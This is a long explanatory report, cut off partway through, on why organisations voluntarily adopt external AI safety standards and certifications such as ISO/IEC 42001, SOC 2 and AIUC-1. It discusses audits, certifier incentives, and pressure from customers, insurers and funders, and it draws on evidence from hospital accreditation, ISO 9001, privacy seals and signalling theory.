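# Why organisations voluntarily adopt external AI safety standards and certifications

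## What does an organisation take on when it adopts an outside AI safety standard?

An external AI safety standard is a set of requirements from a body other than the organisation adopting it. These standards cover safety in a broad sense: who in a company answers for its AI systems, how staff look for harms before release, what records they keep, and what they do when something goes wrong. Governments, industry groups, insurers and international standards organisations write them. Most are voluntary, and *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the binding law on AI as a patchwork that concentrates on the developers of the most powerful systems. Companies adopt external standards anyway, spend money on them and advertise the fact. Researchers have spent decades asking why factories certify their quality systems and why chemical firms sign safety codes, but they have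 been asking the same question about AI for only a few years.

An organisation's obligations depend on what it has adopted, because the word "standard" is used loosely. An organisation that says it follows a standard may have made a promise, adopted written guidance, undergone an audit, or had a product tested.

### Promises, handbooks, audits and tests

A voluntary commitment is a public promise to follow stated practices, usually without an audit or a penalty. For example, the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 governments began, includes a reporting scheme in which companies describe how they manage AI risks and nobody verifies the descriptions. Twenty-four organisations submitted reports in the first round, according to Saeri and colleagues, and reviewers found the answers high-level and hard to compare. A second version, from May 2026, has more structured questions, but a company could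 still complete it without naming any risk that its own AI poses.

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but doing so brings substantial obligations. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) sets out the measures. Signatories must keep each model's documentation for ten years. They must write a framework for identifying and reducing large-scale risks, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. They must also set their own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and if a model fails those criteria, they must keep it off the market or withdraw it.

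A guidance framework is like a handbook. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It sorts good practice into four functions (govern, map, measure, manage) and 72 subcategories. NIST does not certify organisations that follow it. A company can truthfully say it uses the framework whether it works through all 72 subcategories or only a handful.

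ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which means it prescribes how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties and checks itself, but not how good its products must be. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) calls it the first international standard to specify requirements for managing AI. It has the same structure as the older ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, and the same cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. Unlike the NIST framework, it is open to certification, meaning that an outside auditor can state in writing that the organisation meets it.

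Finally, a test examines the product itself. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a test of software that reads emotions from faces, which an art installation used to steer a film according to the viewer's expression. The researchers used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a long questionnaire covering six qualities, including reliability, fairness and data protection. They examined only reliability and fairness. The first version of the software did badly. Its predictions were uncertain, and its data held too little information on race and age to show whether it treated groups equally. After the researchers found better data and rebuilt the model, it met the criteria for both qualities. They were assessing their own work, but running the model exposed weaknesses that a review of its paperwork could have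 missed.

A management system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 does not test AI systems for specific faults. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI, the standard does not mention hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. Its closest provision calls for the organisation to define and document its own measures for verifying and validating its systems, but gives no further instructions. The study describes this generality as a trade-off. It gives outsiders weaker guarantees, but the standard fits almost any organisation and does not need rewriting every time the technology changes.

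### One company's route to a certificate

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since November 2024.

The company first chooses the scope, the part of its business that the certificate will cover. AWS's certificate covers only four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Q Business, an assistant for office work; Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A scope can include just part of a product. When Perforce (2026), an American maker of software tools, announced its certificate, it listed seven items, one of which was the AI function in a diagram-drawing product.

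The company next carries out a risk assessment, in which staff work out what could go wrong with the systems in scope and what they will do about it. An annex to the standard suggests risks to consider, such as model drift, where a system becomes less accurate as real-world conditions diverge from its training data. If a system could seriously affect individuals, groups or society, the company must also carry out an impact assessment that considers those effects. For a speech-to-text service, that might mean asking which accents the software garbles and what could happen if the errors end up in a medical record.

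The company then goes through the standard's list of controls, which are specific safeguards. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* counts thirty-eight of them under nine objectives. In a document called the statement of applicability, the company records whether each control applies and why. It may leave a control out, but it must give a reason, which an auditor can challenge.

The audit then takes place in two stages. In Stage 1, the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the company is ready. In Stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to look for places where people do not do what the documents say. The company has to deal with serious departures before it gets the certificate. To keep the certificate, it needs a shorter surveillance audit every year and a full reassessment after three years. AWS went through its first surveillance audit in November 2025 and reported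 no findings. Its renewal is due in late 2027.

An audit with "no findings" means only that the auditor found the management system in working order, within the scope that the company picked. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that it leaves the meaning of "unacceptable risk" to context, to contracts or, in the EU, to the law. If a developer trained a model that could help someone build a weapon, it could in principle keep its certificate as long as staff assessed the risk, recorded who decided to accept it, and followed the company's own procedure throughout. The EU's voluntary code is stricter on this point, because signatories must hold back a model that fails their own criteria. Autischer and colleagues point out that the certificate also does not establish that a company complies with the AI Act.

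The certificate still has some value, because companies that have never listed their AI systems or decided who may switch one off would have to do both to pass. But a buyer would be wrong to take "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" to mean that the model is safe.

### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor

The company seeking the certificate pays for the audit, so certifiers depend on their clients' fees. SQS, a Swiss certifier, earns most of its turnover from three standards, for quality, environmental management and workplace safety. A certifier known for failing clients may lose them to a less strict competitor.

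The main safeguard is accreditation, in which a further body recognises that a certifier is competent to certify others. National accreditation bodies do most of this work. SQS, for example, is accredited mainly by the Swiss Accreditation Service and also by Accredia, its Italian counterpart. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, by the certifier Bureau Veritas, explains that the accreditor examines the auditors' qualifications, the certification process and the certifier's own management system. The national bodies belong to an international association so that a certificate from one country is recognised in another. That association, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, was formed on 1 January 2026 by a merger of the two that had previously shared the work, according to CertBetter's trade blog, *Industry News*.

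An auditor of factory quality systems may lack the knowledge needed to audit an AI management system. In July 2025 ISO (2025) therefore published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) notes that accreditation bodies can use the document as criteria for assessing certifiers. AWS announced an early accredited certificate eight months before these rules came out, so the body that accredited its auditor had to work without them.

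Accreditation reduces the certifier's conflict of interest but does not remove it. The client still chooses which certifier to hire, and the accreditor oversees the certifier but does not check every client.

### How many organisations have done it

Few organisations appear to have gone as far as getting a certificate. The usual source for such counts is the ISO Survey, which covers only certificates from accredited certifiers. Its latest edition counts certificates as of 31 December 2025 (Global ACI, *ISO Survey 2025*, 2026). The evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 is thinner. Perforce wrote in February 2026 that only a small percentage of organisations worldwide had announced a certificate, but it had just got one itself and stood to gain by looking like a pioneer.

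The older standards show how far certification can spread. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* gives 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001.

Those totals are hard to compare because ISO 9001 dates from 1987, 36 years before ISO/IEC 42001. The survey is also an unreliable measure of growth. Its ISO 9001 total rose by 76 per cent between 2023 and 2024, from 837,978, and a change in how the survey gathered its figures seems a likelier cause than a surge of interest in a standard nearly forty years old. China alone accounts for 651,851 of the ISO 9001 certificates and the United States for 28,783, so the worldwide total is a poor guide to how common certification is in any one country. The AI standard has plenty of potential users. EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from Estonia's standards body, reports that 20 per cent of enterprises in the EU used AI in 2025.

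Counting certificates misses companies that follow a standard without getting certified, or that use the NIST framework, which offers no certificate. The best evidence on these companies comes from what large companies publish. Saeri and colleagues collected 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 71 reported at least one step to reduce an AI risk, and the estimated share for the top 1,000 was about 39 per cent. How many of those steps involved an external standard is unknown. The researchers tried to sort the steps by type, but their coders disagreed so often that they published only the overall total. They also left out model developers without a stock-market listing, including OpenAI and Anthropic. So 71 per cent is roughly an upper limit on visible adoption among the top 100, and the true share using an outside standard could be much lower.

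### Why they might do it

That leaves a small group of organisations paying for an audit that no law requires, and a larger group making promises or borrowing from handbooks. The candidate motives are these:

- Customers ask for the standard, and the company wants their business.
- Investors, funders or insurers give money or better terms to organisations that have adopted it.
- The company already manages its AI well and wants a visible way of proving it to people who cannot look inside.
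- Others in the field have adopted the standard, and a company without it would look careless or out of step.
- The company expects a law and wants to be ready for it.
- The company hopes that visible self-restraint will persuade legislators to leave the field alone.
- The people in charge believe that the practices prevent harm, and would follow them without any reward.

Asking organisations about their motives offers limited help in choosing between these explanations. IFAN, an international federation of standards users, ran a survey in 2025 that received 861 responses. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* reports that quality and safety were the main drivers, while regulation and suppliers' requirements justified day-to-day use. The survey covered standards of every kind, and its respondents were people interested enough in standards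 to respond. More seriously, a manager who cares about safety and one who needs the certificate to keep a contract would both answer "safety", because an organisation that adopts a standard to look responsible would look less so if it admitted this.

Organisations rarely have only one reason for adopting a standard. The sales department may want the certificate for a tender, the lawyers may want a paper trail, and an engineer may have been asking for proper testing for years. A press release can include some or all of an organisation's reasons. Perforce gave several in its announcement, citing its commitment to strong governance, its expectation that customers will increasingly require the certificate, and quicker compliance reviews. These may all be true, but we can't tell from the announcement which of them the project would have gone ahead without.

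Companies also mention AI risk more often each year, but rarely in any depth. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the UK. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025, but only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports discussed it with any substance. If most companies describe the risk only in general terms, their stated reasons for adopting a standard deserve no more trust.

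A company's conduct is better evidence of its motives, because each motive predicts different behaviour. A company that certified to satisfy one large customer should let the certificate lapse when that customer leaves. A company hoping to head off a law should lose interest once the law has passed, but one preparing for it should not. Managers who believe in the practices should extend them to products that no customer, insurer or regulator has asked about.

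## How much do customers, funders and insurers drive adoption?

Financial motives are the easiest to trace, because customers, funders and insurers who want a company to meet a standard usually have to put the demand in writing, such as in a tender, loan agreement or insurance policy. In AI, demands from customers are the best documented and those from funders the least.

### Private customers

Before a large company buys software, its security team usually sends the vendor a questionnaire, which can run to hundreds of questions about passwords, backups, staff access and what happens after a breach. The customer can't easily check the answers, and the vendor has to write a fresh set for every sale. An audit report against an external standard saves both sides work. The security team starts by asking whether the vendor has a report, then accepts it in place of many of the answers, and eventually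 stops considering vendors without one, even though no law requires them to meet the standard.

In the American software industry, the model for this is SOC 2, a report in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on how well a service company protects its customers' data, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's safeguards on a particular date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. Buyers treat SOC 2 much like a certificate, although it is technically an opinion.

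Demand from buyers makes vendors adopt the standard that buyers already know, which may not cover the product's main risk. Voltaire (2026), a company whose AI writes letters about insurance claims, announced a Type 2 report in January 2026. Its chief executive said that the report met the requirements "that enterprise insurers demand". An insurer could learn from the report how Voltaire guards claims data, but not how often its AI misstates a customer's policy.

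Employees also have a personal reason to want the usual report before they approve a vendor. If the vendor is later hacked, they can point to the report instead of having only their own judgement to defend.

In a formal tender, the buyer can either require bidders to be certified to a standard or award points for certification. Points put less pressure on bidders to get certified, because they can make up for not having the certificate with a lower price or a better product.

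Vendors are starting to describe similar demands for AI standards. Fieldguide (2026) sells AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to audit and advisory firms. In May 2026 it announced a credential for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), adding to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 Type 2 report. Fieldguide said the new credential would assure customers that its agents met the requirements of companies' security, legal and procurement teams. Schellman (2026), which audited Fieldguide, had earlier complained that one-off risk assessments were slowing purchases of AI.

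Companies write press releases for customers to read, so mentions of customers' needs in them are weak evidence of why a company sought certification. Fieldguide's spending is stronger evidence of customer pressure. It paid for three audits with overlapping contents, which makes more sense for a company facing several customers' checklists than for one that only wants to improve its own practices. But each audit covers something the others leave out, so a wish to improve could also explain some of the spending, and nobody has published a count of AI sales lost for lack of a certificate.

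### Public buyers

Governments buy a great deal of AI from private vendors and often have few people who can evaluate it. In 2023 a group of American state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition to address this. One of its tools is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. The coalition has grown to more than 600 public bodies, and vendors now generally have to fill in the form before joining it or selling to its members.

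For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine on the vendors' side and ten in public agencies. Two researchers separately scored how much each FactSheet disclosed, from 1 (little or nothing) to 3 (substantial), using a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

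Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 FactSheets earned the top score on intended use and its limits. Twenty-two earned the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used tens of thousands of images, without saying of what. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure of performance but gave no number. Some vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 per cent cut in the time it takes to write a report. None of the vendors who reported results had tested on publicly available data, so an official could not repeat the test or compare two products.

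The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, which vendors saw as a way to advertise, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Vendors also worried that competitors could use public-records laws to obtain anything they told a government. Others could not have answered fully because they had built their products on another company's model and knew little about its training data.

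Officials could use the FactSheets to see whether a product suited the job and to decide what to ask the vendor. If a vendor wrote that human reviewers deal with bias, for example, an official could ask who the reviewers are and what they check. The FactSheets rarely contained enough information for an official to judge quality or risk. Some officials did not want technical detail, and one said they cared only about how the product solved the problem.

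The coalition's requirement got vendors to fill in the form, but its reviewers checked mainly whether the answers were complete, not whether they were accurate or technically sound. A vendor therefore gained little by disclosing a weakness and risked losing a sale. Agencies often fell back on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a rough guide to whether a vendor was well run. This gives vendors a commercial reason to get certified even when no tender requires it, and it means a certificate can influence a purchase even if the official knows little about the system. The 39 FactSheets came from vendors already dealing with the coalition, who may be more open than most.

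### Grants, investors and lenders

Clear cases of a grant-maker, investor or lender requiring an AI safety standard are hard to find. Lenders in other fields do set such requirements. Under the Equator Principles, which have no well-known equivalent for AI, banks agree to fund large projects such as dams and pipelines only if the borrower meets environmental and social standards.

Investors may lack the skills to enforce an AI safety standard. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, cite a survey of 56 people working in venture capital. Seventy-three per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27 per cent thought they had in-house expertise, and 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The paper concludes that independent certification would fill the gap.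 The sample is small and the paper argues for a certification scheme, but the figures are consistent with the shortage of examples of investors requiring certification. Investors who can't tell good practice from bad could use a certificate, but they will also struggle to decide which one to ask for.

When funders can't check what a company tells them, they may reward the claim. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, studied this among companies listed on China's stock exchanges between 2015 and 2024. Their subject is "AI washing", in which a company talks up its AI work beyond what it has done. They measured it by comparing words with patents, using an equation of this form:

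AI words = a + b × AI patents + company characteristics + industry + residual

"AI words" is the logarithm of one plus the number of AI terms in a company's annual report, and "AI patents" is calculated the same way from the number of its AI inventions. The equation predicts a company's "AI words" from its size, industry and patent record. The residual is the actual value minus the predicted one, so a residual of one means that the company used roughly 2.7 times as many AI terms as predicted.

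Companies with higher residuals were more likely to receive a government innovation subsidy the following year. A one-unit increase in the residual was associated with a 3.7 percentage point rise in the chance of a subsidy, or 1.9 points after Xu and colleagues controlled for whether the company was already receiving one. Companies with higher residuals were also slightly more likely to break regulations the following year. Regulators did not question them more often at first, but did two years later.

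Before 2021, companies that habitually overstated their AI work also paid about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points less for debt than other companies. In 2021 China's 14th Five-Year Plan made AI a national priority, and the gap shrank to between 0.1 and 0.15 points. Xu and colleagues argue that the plan led lenders to examine companies' claims more closely. That is plausible, although average borrowing costs had begun to converge the year before.

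The study examined claims about AI capability and included no safety certificates, so it cannot show that funders reward those. Patents are also an imperfect measure, since a company can do serious AI work and keep it secret, but the debt result held when Xu and colleagues excluded software and telecommunications companies, where such secrecy is common. The study does suggest that a funder who asks for evidence of AI safety without checking it would mostly select companies that write well about safety.

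### Insurers

An insurer has a stronger reason than most customers to find out whether a product works, because it pays when the product fails. It also needs to estimate how often the product will fail. Car insurers can use decades of claims for this, but insurers of AI agents have very little claims history. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a poor substitute for that history, since the standard does not mention hallucination.

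AIUC designed AIUC-1 partly to supply the missing evidence. The standard, launched in 2025, has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An outside auditor reviews the company's policies, code settings and logs. AIUC tests the company's agent with thousands of hostile or misleading prompts, many based on real failures, and the company fixes the weaknesses before AIUC issues the certificate. The certificate lasts a year, with further tests at least every quarter. One clause calls for independent evaluators to check for hallucinations at least every three months.

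The test results then go to insurers. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to take out a policy based on the certificate. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), ElevenLabs' agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Insurers used the results to assess the risk and offered cover for losses such as those caused by an agent giving a customer wrong information.

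An insurer could tie a policy to a standard by requiring the certificate for cover or by charging certified companies less. AIUC appears to do some of both. *Why You Should Join*, a blog that profiles start-ups for job-seekers, reports that safer systems get better terms and that companies with riskier systems must fix the faults before they can get cover. A recruiting blog is a weak source for this, and it gives no figure for the better terms. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist made a similar point to Fortune (2025), saying that insurers can often make companies take certain steps to get certified. How much a certificate saves on a premium remains unclear, so the saving can't be compared with the cost of the audit.

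A weakness of this arrangement is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible, as the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC also accredits the auditors, a job that a separate body does for ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt their own business. The strength of that reason depends on how much of those losses AIUC bears. In the ElevenLabs announcement, AIUC credited "leading insurers" with offering the policy, and if those insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC has less reason to be strict.

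Few companies seem to have adopted AIUC-1 so far. ElevenLabs and Fieldguide have announced that they are certified, and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) has audited Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. In November 2026 Sensiba described itself as one of only a few firms accredited to do these audits.

It is also doubtful that insurance attracts them. The ElevenLabs policy covers agents its customers deploy, so it helps sell the product as well as protect against loss. The Fieldguide executives who commented on its certificate talked about sensitive client work and didn't mention insurance. Fin, which makes a customer-service agent, notes on its *AIUC-1 Certification* page that certified companies get a badge for their websites and sales material. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to get certified would be that buyers ask for it.

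AIUC has been trying to get buyers to ask vendors for certification to its standard, AIUC-1. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, agreed to let certified companies show an AIUC-1 mark on their entries in its public registry of vendors. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AIUC partnered in October with the AICPA, the body behind SOC 2. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the result as a combined review for AI agents. Security teams already ask vendors for SOC 2, so adding AIUC-1 to it could bring the new standard into thousands of questionnaires, whether or not the vendor wants insurance.

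### What happens when a large payer is involved: US hospitals

Medicare, a very large payer, gives American hospitals a reason to seek private accreditation. It is the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, and it pays only hospitals that meet federal conditions on matters such as nursing, infection control and record-keeping. To prove that it meets them, a hospital can be inspected by a state agency on the federal government's behalf or accredited by a private organisation that the government has approved, the largest of which is the Joint Commission. The government treats accredited hospitals as meeting the conditions, an arrangement called "deemed status". Accreditation similarly helps American colleges qualify for federal student aid.

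Most hospitals pay for private accreditation even though they could rely on state inspection instead. In a *BMJ* study of 4,400 hospitals (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018), 3,337, or about three-quarters, were accredited and 1,063 relied on state inspection. Medicare money explains why nearly every hospital accepts one or the other, but not why most choose accreditation, since both lead to the same payments. Reputation may play a part, as may private insurers who prefer accredited hospitals.

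Lam and colleagues examined whether patients did better in accredited hospitals. They used Medicare records for more than 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over, admitted between 2014 and 2017 for one of 15 common medical conditions or six common kinds of surgery. They adjusted for differences between the patients and between the hospitals.

| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
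|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' overall rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in deaths from medical conditions was about four patients per thousand, which did not meet the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance. Readmissions for medical conditions were slightly but statistically significantly lower in accredited hospitals. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than those accredited by its competitors.

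These results suggest that a private accreditor can replace a government inspector without much difference to patients. They don't mean that inspection is useless, because every hospital in the study had faced some kind of inspection. They also show that wide adoption is weak evidence that a standard is better than the alternative, since three-quarters of the hospitals paid for a credential that was associated with almost no measurable advantage in patient survival.

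### Do certificates pay?

A company that gets certified to win more business may not win it. The best evidence on this concerns ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, and the wider ISO 9000 family. Certified companies tend to grow faster than others, but the growth could be causing the certification, since growing companies have more money for audits and more large customers asking for them.

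Ann Terlaak and Andrew King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, used eleven years of data on American factories to compare their growth before and after certification. Factories grew faster once certified, and improvements in their operations did not explain the increase. The effect was larger where buyers had more difficulty learning about their suppliers.

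That last result is the most useful against the objection that growth causes certification. The pattern is stronger in industries where buyers know less about suppliers, which makes sense if buyers were using the certificate to choose between factories they could not inspect. The difference is hard to explain if growing factories simply had more cash to spend on audits. Terlaak and King's data can't completely rule out the objection, since a manager might certify because a large new order is already on its way.

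Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, used propensity-score matching to compare companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. They estimated each company's chance of adopting the standard in a given year from what was known about it, then paired adopters with non-adopters whose estimated chance was about the same. In the data they used for these estimates, only about six companies in a thousand adopted the standard in any one year, so they had plenty of non-adopters to choose from.

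Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Levine and Toffel found that, among the companies that survived, adopters had faster growth in sales, jobs, total payroll and average earnings. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. The small effect on injuries is not very surprising, because ISO 9001 covers quality rather than workers' safety. Still, these results show that a certificate can come with a lot of new business and very little change in safety.

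Matching only accounts for differences the researchers can observe. Two companies may have the same size, industry and sales record, but one may have a more ambitious owner or a big customer that has promised to buy once the company is certified. This problem is especially likely to affect the survival result, because an owner who expects to close within two years has little reason to start on ISO 9001.

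Still, the two studies had different weaknesses and both found faster growth after certification, so at least some of this growth likely came from the certificate. Managers who certify for commercial reasons are probably right to expect a benefit. Some of the new business must have come at the expense of competitors without a certificate, though, and that advantage shrinks as those competitors get certified. Once nearly every vendor has a SOC 2 report, for example, the report wins few sales, although a vendor that gave it up could lose many.

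Researchers cannot yet run the same tests on AI certificates. Even the earliest adopters of ISO/IEC 42001 have had less than three years to grow faster than their competitors, and demand for AI boomed during that time. If a certified AI company's sales doubled, sales at its uncertified competitors may have doubled too.

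## When does a certificate tell outsiders anything?

Some companies seek certification because they already manage their AI well and want to prove it. Customers struggle to distinguish them from careless competitors, who can describe themselves in the same words. A certificate can help, but only if it is harder for careless companies to get than for careful ones. Two economics papers from the early 1970s explain why, and later studies of websites and factories show that certificates do not always meet this condition.

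### The market for used cars

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which owners know from experience whether their car is a lemon, American slang for a bad car. Buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell for the same price. That price reflects the quality of the average car, so it is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

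Akerlof gave a numerical example in which the market disappears. In a dollar version of it, the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly between 0 and 2,000 dollars, and a buyer values each car at 50% more than its owner does, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1,000 dollars, only owners who value their cars at 1,000 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 500 to its owner and 750 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1,000. If the price drops to 750, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average remaining car is worth about 560 to a buyer. At any price, buyers value the average car on offer at three-quarters of what it costs, so no cars are sold.

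*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes a similar danger in the market for the most capable AI models. Less cautious developers can make similar claims to responsible ones while spending less on safety. An AI buyer is better placed than a car buyer in one way, because a few days' use shows how well a model writes code or summarises documents. But it won't show how the model behaves in rare situations or under attack, which is what safety spending is meant to improve.

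Akerlof listed several remedies. A guarantee makes the seller pay if the product fails. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less of everything the company sells. Licences and diplomas certify that doctors and graduates have reached a certain level of skill. He added that the certifier has to be credible, and gave the example of students whose talents go unrecognised because employers don't trust their schools.

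### What a certificate has to cost

Michael Spence's work on signalling explains when a certificate is credible. A signal, in his sense, is a visible act that reveals a hidden quality to outsiders because the act is more expensive or difficult for those who lack that quality.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education as its example. Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y, in money and effort, and the more productive workers half that. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least an amount y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers will get that much education if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, and the less productive workers won't if 2 − y* is less than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. The employer then finds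 that educated workers are more productive, even if they learned nothing useful.

The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical AI market. Suppose half of developers are careful and half are careless, and buyers would pay 2 million extra to a developer they knew to be careful. A careful developer can get a certificate for 1 million because it already tests its models and keeps records. A careless one would have to spend 3 million to build these practices or fake them convincingly. Only the careful developers get certified, so buyers can rely on the certificate.

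Now suppose certifiers become lenient, and the cost of certification falls to 0.3 million for careful developers and 0.5 million for careless ones. A certificate earns careless developers 2 million, so they all get one. Buyers learn that only half of certified developers are careful, so they cut the premium to 1 million.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a strict audit | 1 million | 3 million |
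| Gain from certifying, at a premium of 2 million | 1 million | Loss of 1 million |
| Cost of a lenient audit | 0.3 million | 0.5 million |
| Gain from certifying, at a premium of 1 million | 0.7 million | 0.5 million |

Every developer still gains by certifying, because buyers would assume that a developer without a certificate was careless and pay it nothing extra. But because they all certify, buyers can't use the certificate to tell who is careful. Spence found that the same can happen in the job market, where employers can go on requiring a qualification indefinitely even though it gives them no information about applicants. The developers would all be better off without certificates, since buyers would still pay the average premium of 1 million and nobody would pay for audits, but a developer that stopped certifying alone would lose the premium.

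Even the lenient audit cost careful developers less than careless ones, so a difference in cost is not enough to make a certificate informative. The premium also has to be higher than the careful developer's cost and lower than the careless developer's. A strict certificate can therefore become less informative when buyers want it more, for instance because governments make it a condition of tenders. Suppose the premium buyers would pay a developer they knew to be careful rises to 4 million, while a strict audit still costs a careless developer 3 million. Careless developers then get certified until the premium falls to 3 million, which happens when three-quarters of certified developers are careful. At that point, a third of careless developers have certificates. The certificate is still informative, but buyers can no longer rely on it completely.

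### Website seals that attracted the wrong sites

A certificate can even be a bad sign, if untrustworthy companies are keener than others to get it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested for this among privacy seals, the badges that websites display to reassure visitors. He started from a simple rule. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

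In words, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have the seal than untrustworthy ones.

To find out which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data on about half a million popular websites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked for spyware.

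Sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it (5.4 per cent against 2.5 per cent). The result held when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can be judged untrustworthy for more reasons. Only three of the 287 sites with a competing seal, BBBOnLine, were untrustworthy, although with numbers that small the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance.

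The two seals charged similar maximum fees, so price doesn't explain the difference. TRUSTe, whose income came from the sites it certified, relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints against businesses, and to have a satisfactory record with it. A company that planned to mistreat visitors to its site would find BBBOnLine's requirements much harder to meet. The extra checks also made BBBOnLine slow, and it eventually closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

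TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's finding, because a certifier can turn away that many applicants and still attract a worse group than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules mostly concerned privacy policies. A site could send its members hundreds of emails a week and keep the seal. Edelman answered that visitors read the seal as a general sign of good conduct, whatever the rules behind it.

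Visitors should eventually learn to ignore a seal like this, but Edelman suggested that they learn slowly. By his measure, none of TRUSTe's 28 member sites was untrustworthy in January 1998, compared with 3.4 per cent of more than 1,500 in January 2006. He had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so this trend is less certain than the comparison between seals.

### What ISO 14001 revealed about factories

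ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, is a closer match for ISO/IEC 42001 than websites' privacy seals, which were cheap and often involved little checking. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is a management-system standard. It requires an outside audit and sets no limit on how much a factory may pollute. Members of the committee that wrote it told the US Congress that certification would help distinguish companies committed to environmental excellence from those doing the bare minimum.

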